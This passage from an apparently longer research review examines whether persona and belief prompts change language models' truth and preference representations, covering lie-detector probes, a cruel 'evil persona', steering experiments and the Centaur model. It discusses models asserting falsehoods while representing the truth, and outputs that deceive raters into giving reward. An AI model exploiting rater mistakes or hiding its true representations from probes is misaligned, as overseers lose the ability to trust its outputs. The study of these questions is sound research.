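Although prompting left the truth scores nearly unchanged overall, it did affect the two kinds of falsehood differently. Sturgeon and colleagues measure this as

gap = (change for believed falsehoods) − (change for rejected falsehoods)

At layer 56 of Llama, prompting gave a gap of 0.86, which was positive for all 15 personas. The gap was 0.93 for fine-tuning on in-character answers, 0.56 for character training and 0.46 for the list of facts. These values are in the probe's raw units, so 0.86 does not mean that the aether claim moved most of the way from false to true.

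The study gives the gap for character training in both units, which allows a rough conversion. With the original probe at layer 56, that gap is 0.56 in raw units and about 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the same ratio holds for prompting, its gap of 0.86 raw units is about 0.06. For Qwen, the figure on the scale from 0 to 1 is available directly. Prompting gave a gap of 0.033, and the gap was positive for only nine of the 15 personas.

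At layer 30, the persona prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement, so the believed falsehoods did not necessarily move towards the truth. Scores fell by 2.38 raw units for simple truths, 1.88 for rejected falsehoods and 0.91 for believed falsehoods. The largest fall is more than twice the smallest, so the prompt did more than shift the baseline.

The layer 30 figures call for some caution, however, because in a chat format the plain-text probe failed to separate true statements from false ones at layers 24 to 30 of Llama. At layer 56 it ranked 92% of true–false pairs correctly, so the researchers used that layer for their main comparison.

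Their control experiments suggest that only part of the effect is specific to the character. In Llama, a list of 32 facts about the right person gave a gap of 0.88. A mix of facts about the other personas gave 0.67, about three quarters as much, and neutral encyclopedia facts gave 0.33. In Qwen, only facts about the right person had a positive effect, of 1.18.

When the model was prompted to play Darwin, truths he rejected, such as the statement about drifting continents, also didn't get significantly lower truth scores than truths he accepted. Only character training lowered their scores, by 0.146 relative to the accepted truths. It also made Llama deny modern truths more often, by 37.5 percentage points. Raters often make mistakes because they don't know something, but a prompt that says what Darwin didn't know evidently doesn't remove that knowledge from the model's activations.

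### Whether the probe measures truth

A small movement along a truth probe's direction is informative only if the direction represents truth. The probe was trained on simple statements, in which many other properties correlate with truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as agreement with most of the examples in their training data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) warns that probes may learn features that merely correlate with the truth label. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

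In the paper's own results, the falsehoods that the personas believed scored 0.43 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38. The falsehoods that the personas rejected started at almost the same level. Without a persona, then, the probe placed both kinds of historical falsehood more than a third of the way from an average false statement to an average true one, so a score of 0.38 can't be read as a 38% belief in a claim such as the existence of the aether.

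Plausibility could also produce the selective effect. Setting a conversation in 1882 makes a sentence about the aether more likely but doesn't make one about an invented battle any more likely. A probe that responds partly to likelihood would then show a gap even if the model's representation of the facts stayed the same.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this sort of confusion directly. They asked Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models questions such as whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona who denied the facts, such as a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer or a flat-earther. The researchers then placed both answers after the persona prompt, so a probe could not tell them apart by the prompt alone.

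Three other tests separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. In the first, worked examples made false answers more likely than true ones. In the second, the persona privately held a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but was not told to express it. In the third, the right answer broke a formatting rule. For example, if the rule requires square brackets, "(13)" is the right answer to 7 + 6 in the wrong format, and "[11]" is a wrong answer in the right format.

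The table gives the AUROC for four probes on Llama. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the false answer above the true one.

| Probe | Both answers under the persona | False answer more likely | Persona has a false belief | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on plain-text statements | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Fitted on statements in the assistant's turn | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
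| The same, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fitted on the model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |

The plain-text probe resembles the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, and it did poorly under a persona. That weakens their inference, because a probe that detects truth poorly in this setting might also miss a change in what the model represents as true. But von Klinski and colleagues chose their layers by a different rule and read the activations in the assistant's answer, so 0.607 isn't a direct measurement of the other study's probe. The plain-text probe also passed the likelihood test easily, which makes the simplest version of the plausibility objection less convincing. It doesn't rule the objection out, because a statement can be familiar from old books without being the most likely next answer in a conversation.

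The third probe gives the best evidence that models still represent the facts during role-play. It reached 0.976 under the persona and stayed at 0.900 or above in all three models. As in the Alice and Bob models, the truth could still be read from the model's internal states while the model asserted something else. However, the researchers built the probe's training data to separate truth from obedience, so it was likely to find whichever direction remained stable during role-play. Its success doesn't show that every direction associated with truth is stable.

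The "Did you lie?" probe, however, scored 0.328, meaning it usually ranked the persona's false answer above the true one. So at least one direction that can separate honest answers from lies elsewhere does follow the role. The probe's failure on the formatting test suggests that this direction may represent whether an answer is the one the prompt calls for. If so, the direction would be of little use to a reward probe, as would the upcoming answer in the Alice and Bob models.

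The other objection is that Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn. The user says that the aether transmits light, and the model playing Darwin only reads it. As von Klinski and colleagues point out, it is therefore unclear whether the model would have said so itself. Sturgeon and colleagues do report that scoring statements in the assistant's turn made no significant difference, but the appendix they cite for this describes a different check, on whether the probe remains stable after fine-tuning.

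This gap is serious for a study of whether models believe what they say, but it matters less for the belief prompt. An evaluator judges somebody else's output, and the prompted model would likewise receive the behaviour as input, so the user's turn is arguably the better place to measure.

### What the perpendicular direction shows

Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a second probe to separate the falsehoods that the personas believed from those they rejected. This probe was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine of −0.003. They conclude that the model represents what a figure would endorse and what is true as different properties.

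That would matter for Lang and Forré if they had measured the endorsement direction while the model was playing the figure. They mention no persona prompt when describing the endorsement probe and don't state which activations they fitted it on. In the scores reported beside it, believed falsehoods averaged −1.10 on the truth probe and rejected ones −0.97, in raw units. Under the persona prompt, believed falsehoods should have scored higher than rejected ones, since their scores fell much less. These scores look like those of the model with no persona, so they probably fitted the endorsement probe on activations from that model too.

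If so, the second probe shows that a model reading a plain sentence about the aether can represent something like "people used to think this". Familiarity or style may also contribute to the result, given how Claude wrote the two kinds of falsehood. The probe doesn't show where the model represents Darwin's opinion when it is told to be Darwin, or whether that instruction changes the truth direction.

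Two probes' readings can be correlated even when the cosine between their directions is near zero. Suppose one probe reads only the first of two activations, the other reads only the second, and the two activations have a correlation of 0.8. The probes' directions are perpendicular, but their readings also have a correlation of 0.8.

Even a slight overlap can matter. Let e be the endorsement direction, scaled to length 1, and w the truth probe's weights. Removing e from the activations h changes the truth score to

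⟨h′, w⟩ = ⟨h, w⟩ − ⟨h, e⟩⟨e, w⟩

In the models with character training, the cosine between the endorsement direction e and w was only 0.04 to 0.06. The last term can still be large, because believed and rejected falsehoods lie far apart along e. When Sturgeon and colleagues removed e from Llama's activations, 61% of the gap between the two kinds of falsehood remained. The endorsement direction therefore accounted for over a third of the gap, even though it was almost perpendicular to w.

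### When role-play does flip the scores

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* found much larger shifts than the study of historical figures did. In one conversation, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, Gemma 3 27B's factuality scores had flipped for questions about chakras, with false answers scoring higher than true ones. Scores for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

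The researchers' training data for the probe included a prompt that declares an "opposite day" and asks for false answers, much as von Klinski's group did with their best probe, so the probe wasn't simply responding to an instruction to answer wrongly. That group also tested Gemma 3 27B, so the type of model can't explain the disagreement either. Two remaining differences might explain it. The chakra conversation built up over several turns, whereas the flat-earther role was set up in a single prompt. The questions that flipped were also ones the conversation had been about, on which the model was right only 77.8% of the time to begin with.

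The effect appeared even when the conversation was replayed from another model's script. It was much weaker after science-fiction stories that were clearly presented as fiction. This suggests making the belief prompt longer than one sentence, for example by including several earlier turns in which the model has already judged outputs as the evaluator would. However, those turns might only teach the model which answers to give.

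One-line instructions change a model's activations. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge statements truthfully, neutrally or incorrectly. The instruction to judge incorrectly shifted the models' internal features substantially, mostly in the early and middle layers, while the truthful and neutral instructions gave similar results. Some of that shift may just represent the instruction. Probes could also predict the model's answer under all three instructions, but this can't show whether its representation of the truth changed, because when a model always reverses the facts, a probe for its answer is also a probe for the truth with the sign flipped.

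### From Darwin to a present-day rater

Llama answered every identity question in character, but its truth scores hardly moved. This is the experiment's clearest reason for caution about the belief prompt, because it suggests that how well a model plays a role is a poor guide to what changes inside it. Lang and Forré's prompt is much less detailed than the Darwin prompt, which specifies a period, a manner and a list of things Darwin didn't know.

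In the earlier example of the three robot clips, if the prompt moved the activations 6% of the way from the truth to the rater's belief, the reward for the deceptive miss would fall only from 0.50 to 0.47. A 20% shift, about what character training produced with a refitted probe, would lower it to 0.38.

But the aether may be an unusually hard case. Modern texts agree that it doesn't exist, and the model learned this before it received the prompt. In contrast, the model has to work out from the output it is given whether a particular program works or a robot hand is holding a ball, and it may be unsure. The chakra conversation suggests that context can change what a model represents as true about a specific case like these more easily than it changes general knowledge. A belief prompt might therefore change how the model represents one ambiguous output more than a persona prompt changes how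 it represents the history of science.

A rater's mistake is harder for a model to identify than a historical figure's. The model can recall from books that Victorians believed in the aether, but no book records that a rater with ten minutes to spare will miss the error on line 40 of a new program. The model has to notice the error itself, judge that the rater wouldn't, and then represent the program as correct. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* shows that at least the last step can depend on the prompt. After fine-tuning on documents saying that "Qwen3" believes a certain falsehood, a model acted as though it believed the falsehood only when the prompt called it Qwen3. However, the documents had already told the model what the mistaken belief was.

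The probe in these experiments measures whether a whole statement is true, not whether an output has a particular feature, such as code that runs. A belief prompt could change how the model represents such features without changing how it represents general truth, or the reverse. A truth probe also can't detect a change in what the model represents as good, which researchers have studied separately with preference probes.

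## What models represent as preferable under different personas

A rating reflects what the rater likes as well as what they believe. A belief prompt that hardly moves a model's truth scores, as with the historical figures, might therefore still change what the model represents as good. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues looked for a direction in models' activations that tracks which tasks a model prefers, and tested whether it follows the persona the model is playing. They applied a probe fitted under one persona, unchanged, to another, which makes the paper useful for judging Lang and Forré's proposal. However, the labels come from the models' own choices, and none of the personas is a human rater.

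### From choices to a preference probe

The researchers showed a model two tasks at a time, such as a maths problem and a request for a short story, and let it choose which one to complete. They then gave each task a number, called its utility, so that the utilities explained the choices as well as possible. An earlier report on the same project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula as

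P(the model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where μ_A and μ_B are the two utilities and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Tasks with equal utilities each win half the time. A task with a lead of 1 wins 84% of the time, and one with a lead of 2 wins 98% of the time. This is a Thurstonian model, which does the same job as the Bradley–Terry model with a slightly different curve.

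Comparing every pair of 6,000 tasks would take about 18 million choices. Gilg and colleagues used a procedure from *Utility Engineering* (2025) that starts with random pairs, fits the utilities, and then selects pairs with close utilities and few previous comparisons, since a choice between a task the model strongly prefers and one it avoids would add little information. In the earlier report, about 15 comparisons per task were enough for utilities from repeat runs to correlate with the original ones at 0.94.

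The tasks included real user requests, competition maths and harmful requests. To fit the probe, the researchers gave the model one task at a time, with no choice to make, and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt. They used 5,000 tasks for fitting and 1,000 for testing. On the test tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.867 for Google's Gemma-3-27B and 0.943 for Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. When they tested the probe on a topic left entirely out of the fitting, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

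A probe could predict a model's choices well without finding anything like a preference. If a model usually chooses maths, a probe that recognises maths problems will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues call what this probe finds a descriptive representation. They call a representation evaluative if it influences choices, changes when the model's preferences change, and has the same meaning for things that otherwise have little in common.

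For comparison, they fitted a second probe to the same utilities using a text encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers and makes no choices. This probe predicted the utilities less well than the probes on Gemma and Qwen. But the earlier report suggests that a task's content explains a good deal. On left-out topics, a probe on Gemma reached 0.82, and a probe on Gemma before it was trained as an assistant reached 0.63. A probe on the same text encoder did nearly as well as the one that reached 0.63.

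### The same tasks under an evil persona

A stricter test changes the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same topics. After each request, they inserted a reply that complied with it and applied the probe at the end of the reply. They did this once without a persona and once with a prompt telling the model it was Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive work.

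| Persona | Harmful minus benign: probe on Gemma | Harmful minus benign: probe on the text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

For the default assistant, both probes scored the benign conversations higher than the harmful ones. Under the evil persona, the probe on Gemma scored the harmful ones higher, but the probe on the encoder did not, although the encoder received the same persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues conclude that a description of the conversation isn't enough to produce this reversal.

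But the encoder's gap did shrink by 69%, so much of the movement towards zero may come from the wording of the conversation. When the prompt told the model to lie, the encoder probe's preference for true statements even reversed, as Gemma's did. The harm result therefore shows that Gemma combined the persona and the request in a way that this encoder didn't, though a better encoder might have.

The flip appeared clearly only in Gemma, at the end of the inserted reply. At the end of the user's request, the gap narrowed in both models without changing sign, and the same happened in Qwen after the reply. A control persona called Aura, which believes it has subjective experiences, also narrowed the gap without reversing it, so a persona prompt doesn't simply scramble the scores.

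Although the researchers had fitted the probe to choices between tasks, it also separated true statements from false ones. In Gemma, true statements scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher on average than false ones. Under a prompt that described a compulsive liar, the difference became −1.84, so false statements scored higher. In this test the model had been asked to say the statement, and a liar can prefer saying something false while still representing it as false. The result is therefore consistent with the stable truth scores in the experiments with historical figures.

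Smaller changes in the prompt also changed the probe's score. Telling a model "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" changed how often it chose tasks about cheese, and across eight such subjects the change in the probe's score correlated with the change in behaviour at about 0.95. In another test, the prompt gave the model a ten-sentence biography in which only one sentence varied, saying that the person either liked or disliked some subject. The Gemma probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons. Because the task's content stayed the same, it is harder to explain these results by that content, though a good reader of the prompt could also predict them.

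### One probe for seven personas

Each persona could have its own representation of what is preferable, or several could share one. To find out, Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's utilities separately for the default assistant and six prompted personas: a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, Aura and the evil Damien Kross. They then applied the assistant's probe to activations recorded under each of the six personas.

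The evil persona and the assistant had slightly opposed preferences, with a correlation of −0.146 between their utilities. The assistant's probe still predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.243.

The first number matters because it indicates how a probe would do if it always predicted the assistant's preferences. Suppose its output under the evil persona were still the assistant's utilities plus unrelated noise, with the same accuracy as before. Its expected correlation with the evil persona's utilities would be

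0.867 × (−0.146) ≈ −0.13

A positive correlation therefore means that the readings changed with the persona, in roughly the right direction.

But a correlation of +0.243 is still weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. If the predictions and utilities both roughly follow a bell curve, the probe would order about 58% of task pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Beating a negative baseline shows that the two personas share something, but this probe would predict the evil persona's preferences poorly.

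When a probe fitted on one persona was applied to another persona's activations, its predictions correlated with the second persona's utilities more strongly than the first persona's utilities did. This held for all 42 combinations, with an average correlation of about 0.44. With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, fitting on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71. A reward probe might likewise transfer better if researchers fitted it under several differently worded belief prompts.

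However, the probes remained strongly biased towards the persona they were fitted on. In 30 combinations that did not involve the default assistant, their predictions correlated on average at 0.674 with the utilities of that persona, and at only 0.43 with those of the persona they were meant to predict. The seven probes' weights also pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09. As with the endorsement and truth probes, this difference in direction alone doesn't rule out a shared representation, but it means that any shared representation shouldn't be assumed to be identical across personas.

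The choice of persona also matters. In the earlier report, a probe on Gemma predicted a prompted villain's utilities at 0.38 but a sadist's at −0.16. The sadist reversed the usual preferences most thoroughly, preferring harmful requests to every other kind of task.

Results for fine-tuned personas are mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the ordinary model beat the baseline for all 11 fine-tuned characters, although the researchers chose the best layer for each one. In Qwen, probes barely transferred between the assistant and a fine-tuned sadist. The assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe scored +0.05 on the assistant's, although each worked well on its own persona. These mixed results are another reason to be careful about replacing the belief prompt with fine-tuning.

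### Changing the model's choices

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma with the assistant probe's direction. While the model read a pair of tasks, they added the direction to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other's. When they scaled the direction to 6% of the activations' average size, the model chose the task they had added it to about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

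The same direction also worked under all six personas, where the share rose from about 5% to 95% on average. Steering only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect. Unlike the correlations, these results show that some later part of the model responds to this direction when it chooses, whichever persona it is playing. They don't show that every persona arrives at its preferences in the same way, because the personas could share the mechanism that turns a score into a choice even if each computes the score differently.

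Steering had a much smaller effect in the earlier report, changing choices by only about 17 percentage points. That report used a probe from layer 31, whereas the later work found that steering was effective mainly between layers 17 and 26, which may explain much of the difference. The researchers chose the 6% endpoint after looking at the results, so the near-total control is an exploratory finding.

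The probe predicted preferences even better in Qwen-3.5-122B than in Gemma, but steering had about one fifteenth of the effect. As with the birth-year probes, accurate prediction did not guarantee influence on the model's behavior. However, the pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen sends each word through only some of its components. Steering along a single direction is known to work less well in such models.

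Even in Gemma, the direction isn't necessary for choosing. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, the model made the same choice in 98 to 99% of cases. Removing a random direction changed more choices. The researchers suggest that the computation is spread over many directions, so the model can choose the same way without this one. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) calls the steering result the strongest evidence to date for something like a common scale of value that drives a model's choices. But he takes the removal result to mean that the researchers have found at most part of the mechanism.

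Another experiment suggests that the rest of the mechanism may partly store "choose the second one", much like the "second drink" mark in the stories about Bob and Carla. The researchers copied the activations at the end of a prompt into a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order. In a sample of 200 orderings, this reversed the choice about 84% of the time. When the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the copied activations still reversed the choice about 31% of the time.

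### Preference or compliance

The evil persona's prompt explicitly describes Damien Kross as wanting to cause harm, so the probe might measure how well something complies with the prompt. In that case, the flip would show that the model had understood its instructions, but not that what it represents as preferable had changed.

Gilg and colleagues offer several replies to the objection that the direction simply strengthens obedience to the persona prompt, and the best one comes from steering. When they added the direction, the evil persona chose whichever task they steered it towards, including benign tasks that its prompt told it to despise. Stronger obedience should have pushed it towards the harmful task wherever they applied the direction. Steering still worked when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier turn of the conversation. The evil persona then chose the steered task between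 10% and 90% of the time, compared with between 6% and 94% when the prompt and the tasks were in the same message.

They also point out that they fitted the probe without any persona prompt, and that it transferred to characters fine-tuned into Llama, which had no persona prompt either. Prompts with conflicting preferences are further evidence. A model told to love maths and hate cheese has no clear instruction about a maths problem involving cheese, yet the probe followed its choices.

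These replies work well against the idea of a general obedience dial, but less well against the possibility that the direction marks a particular task as the one the context calls for. Under the evil prompt, that would normally be the harmful task, but adding the direction to a benign task's words could mark the benign one instead. A reader of the earlier report similarly suggested that the probe might detect what the model's next reply is likely to focus on. The response was that the probe reads one task at a time, with no choice in the prompt. This rules out a simple record of which option is about to be chosen, but not a record of how well a task suits the model's current role. Gilg and colleagues accept that explanations based on instruction following or a task's salience remain possible.

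Independent evidence suggests that prompted values do involve some compliance. Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, gave several models real user questions, sometimes with an instruction to hold a value such as security or tradition. For each value, they averaged the activations for replies that expressed it and subtracted the average for replies that did not. This gave one direction, v_d, for values the model expressed by default, and another, v_p, for values it expressed on instruction. To isolate what was specific to the instruction, they removed the part of v_p that lies along v_d:

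remainder = v_p − (⟨v_p, v_d⟩ / ⟨v_d, v_d⟩) v_d

The two directions overlapped, and either could make a model express the value. But the components specific to prompted values also made models follow instructions more closely in general, even in translation tasks unrelated to the value.

This matters more for Lang and Forré than for Gilg and colleagues, who could fit their probe without a persona prompt and so had some protection against picking up a component that appears only when there is an instruction to follow. Lang and Forré have to fit their reward probe with the belief prompt in place. A component that marks the outputs a typical evaluator is supposed to approve could therefore cause the same trouble as the separate direction for the rater's answer.

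### From choosing tasks to rating outputs

Preferring a task is different from judging an output. A model might choose to write a limerick over a tax summary and still represent a particular limerick as bad. Williams separates preferences from judgements about value, and both from role-play, in which a model represents a character's attitudes to act them out. The test with inserted replies comes closest to rating an output, since it applied the probe to a finished exchange. But the harmful replies did what the user had asked, so the test didn't require the probe to detect whether the work was done well.

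More fundamentally, the evil persona differs from the assistant in its values rather than its beliefs. It can recognise a harmful reply as well as the assistant can, and it prefers that reply because of the harm. In Lang and Forré's notation, the persona prompt changed R, the list of feature rewards, whereas a belief prompt should change ε(o), the rater's beliefs, and leave R unchanged. The flip in Gemma therefore doesn't show that a belief prompt works, even on a small scale.

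Mallen and colleagues found that their models' middle layers represented what Alice would call true separately from what Bob would. For preferences, Gemma seems to have a direction for "the current persona likes this" that is at least partly shared across personas. If a reward probe relied on that direction, removing the belief prompt would switch it from measuring what the rater likes, given the rater's beliefs, to measuring what the assistant likes, given what the assistant represents as true.

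Suppose raters value a short correct answer at 1 and everything else at 0, but miss a mistake in one short answer. Suppose also that the assistant dislikes mistakes but prefers long answers. A probe that depended only on how much the current persona likes each answer would give these scores.

| Output | Score with the belief prompt | Score without it | Value by the rater's standards |
|---|---|---|---|
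| Short and correct | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Short, with a mistake the rater misses | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long and correct | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Removing the prompt corrects the rater's mistake but also replaces the rater's taste with the assistant's. This replacement would show only where the two disagree about what they like. A test on outputs that everyone would value alike, such as a robot's grasp, could miss it and make the method appear to work perfectly.

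If the direction marked what the prompt calls for, as the compliance reading holds, removing the belief prompt would similarly leave a score for what suits the default assistant. The change would probably be incomplete, because Gilg's probes stayed closer to the persona they were fitted on than to the one they were applied to. A reward probe with the same bias could keep part of the rater's taste, which Lang and Forré want, but also part of the rater's mistaken approval.

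## Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in experiments

A persona prompt can only draw on what a model already represents about people. Fine-tuning, Lang and Forré's alternative to the belief prompt, might do more. The main evidence for this is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced in a preprint. In the *Nature* version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), they report that training the model to predict people's choices also brought its activations closer to human brain activity.

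### One trial as text

Centaur's training data, called Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Most of the experiments concern learning and decision-making. Binz and colleagues picked experiments that had public data on every trial and could be put into words without losing much, and they wrote the text versions by hand. Each text gives the instructions and then one participant's whole session, with every choice and its result.

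In one experiment, participants learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens. They press I to plant a tree and J to reject it. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, print part of the text of one session. The participant gets a tree with a leafiness of 4 and a branchiness of 1 in the North garden, presses J and earns nothing. The text also includes the 50 points that planting the tree would have earned. Double angle brackets mark the key the participant pressed, and Centaur must predict that key from all the text before it.

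Suppose Centaur gives J a probability of 0.7 and I a probability of 0.3. Its score is the negative log-likelihood,

loss = −ln P(the key the person pressed)

which is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 here, and would have been −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if the person had pressed I. Lower is better, and tossing a coin gives 0.69. A model that knew the tree would grow well, and so gave I a probability of 0.9, would have a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. Centaur's training therefore rewards it for predicting a choice that cost the person 50 points, where most training would reward it for finding the better choice.

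### Fine-tuning and new experiments

Centaur starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose own weights stay fixed. Binz and colleagues added a small trainable correction to the model's linear layers, so that an input X gives

output = XW + αXL₁L₂

where W is the layer's original table of weights and α sets the strength of the correction. L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, and L₂ expands those eight to the size of the output. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W has 64 million entries and the correction has 128,000. The training loss counted only people's responses, so Centaur did not have to learn to write instructions or predict results.

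The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that are not in Psych-101. One was a version of the two-step task with magic carpets instead of rockets. In the original, participants choose between two rockets, each of which usually flies to one planet but sometimes to the other. They then pick one of two aliens on that planet, who may give them treasure. Another experiment, Maggie's farm, had three options, while the most similar training experiments had two. A third tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had excluded from the training data.

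The table gives average losses. The cognitive models are ones that psychologists designed for particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur's loss of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the person's actual choice, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for role-play, reasoning or following instructions predicted people's choices no better than the original, so the gain comes from the human data rather than from fine-tuning in general.

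Centaur has an advantage in the comparison with the cognitive models because it can adjust its predictions when a person's earlier choices suggest that they learn slowly. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters for each cognitive model, such as learning speed, to all the training participants together.

In a harder test, Centaur had to generate whole sessions, with its own choices fed back into the text. It averaged 54.1 on a gambling task, compared with 52.8 for people. In the two-step task, some people repeat whatever led to treasure, and others work out which planet a rocket usually reaches. Centaur's simulated participants included both kinds and mixtures of the two. Reproducing this variety is better than predicting an average person, and most of the prompted simulations in earlier sections did not achieve it.

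### Predicting people from their habits

A model can score well on these tests without paying much attention to the task. If somebody repeats their previous choice 80% of the time, a model that knows only this habit has an average loss of

−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50

which is already lower than the cognitive models' 0.56, although that average covers many different tasks.

Liu and Ding tested how much Centaur relies on such patterns. They took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and changed the text in three ways. One version left out the instructions. Another kept only the keys the person had pressed. The last replaced the instructions with an order to output J whenever the double brackets appear, whatever else the text contains.

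Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when given either no instructions or the misleading instruction. When given only the keys, it beat them on two of the four. But it did significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so its predictions depended at least partly on the task.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The misleading instruction is their weakest evidence. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the session shows that participant pressing other keys, so it would be reasonable to predict that the participant won't follow the instruction. The version with only the keys is stronger evidence, because it contains nothing about trees or gardens. But Liu and Ding chose the tasks where Centaur had done best, and those may be the tasks where habits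 help most.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur outperformed the cognitive models even when the text contained no task, but underperformed in other tasks when the text left out the person's earlier choices. Centaur's developers had seen something similar in two experiments, one on gambles and one on delayed rewards, in which the model had to predict each choice without the earlier ones. Its predictions were then only as accurate as those of the cognitive models, and reached about half of the estimated maximum accuracy possible given that people choose inconsistently.

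This would be a serious weakness in a simulated rater. If someone approves 80% of outputs, a model can easily predict their ratings from their past ones without representing what they believed about any particular output. A "typical human evaluator" also has no past ratings for the model to use.

### Superhuman memory

Despite its training on human choices, Centaur apparently still has the superhuman memory that prompted models showed in digit tests. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. They could also prompt it to respond with reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers concludes that nobody should trust the model outside its training data. That conclusion is too strong given the results with magic carpets and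 Maggie's farm, although those experiments resemble the training data in ways that a 256-digit list doesn't.

The text format may be part of the problem. Participants had to remember what had happened twenty trials ago, while Centaur's prompt contains a written record of the session. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that the researchers never gave people the text version, so nobody knows how people would behave with the same information as the model.

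Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that Centaur's accuracy isn't special. They gave five general-purpose models a description of the two-step task, and the best of these, Llama 4 Maverick, had an average loss of 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51 with the carpets. But the models could also look up which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, and participants could not. Without this information, the loss rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, barely better than a coin toss. Any model that knows where the treasure is will agree fairly often with people who are good at finding it. Centaur's loss was also estimated by a different method, as Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge, so this experiment is weak evidence against Centaur.

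*Centaur: A model without a theory* raises a more philosophical objection, that a model could behave like a person under every test and still teach psychologists nothing about why people behave as they do.

Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the newer findings for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but they had not answered by the time of publication. Their *Nature* paper partly answers the complaint about explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, suggested that people count the positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula got wrong. In these choices, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A formula that mixed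 the two rules fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did, scoring 71.7 against 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. Centaur helped show what the first formula had missed, but the explanation came from the revised formula. The paper describes turning Centaur into a theory of cognition as the next step.

Lang and Forré need activations that carry the right information, so for their purposes it doesn't matter whether Centaur explains anything. Of the published tests of Centaur described here, only those using brain recordings examine its activations.

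### From activations to brain activity

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow that accompany activity in different parts of the brain. Binz and colleagues used existing fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task, which was presented with either magic carpets or an abstract story. Their analysis has four steps.

1. Give the model the text of a participant's session and record its activations before each choice and after each result.
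2. Compress the activations into the fewest components that keep 95% of their variance.
3. For each participant and brain region, fit a weighted sum of these components to the region's recorded activity in two of the three scanning blocks.
4. Use the same weights to predict the region's activity in the third block, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

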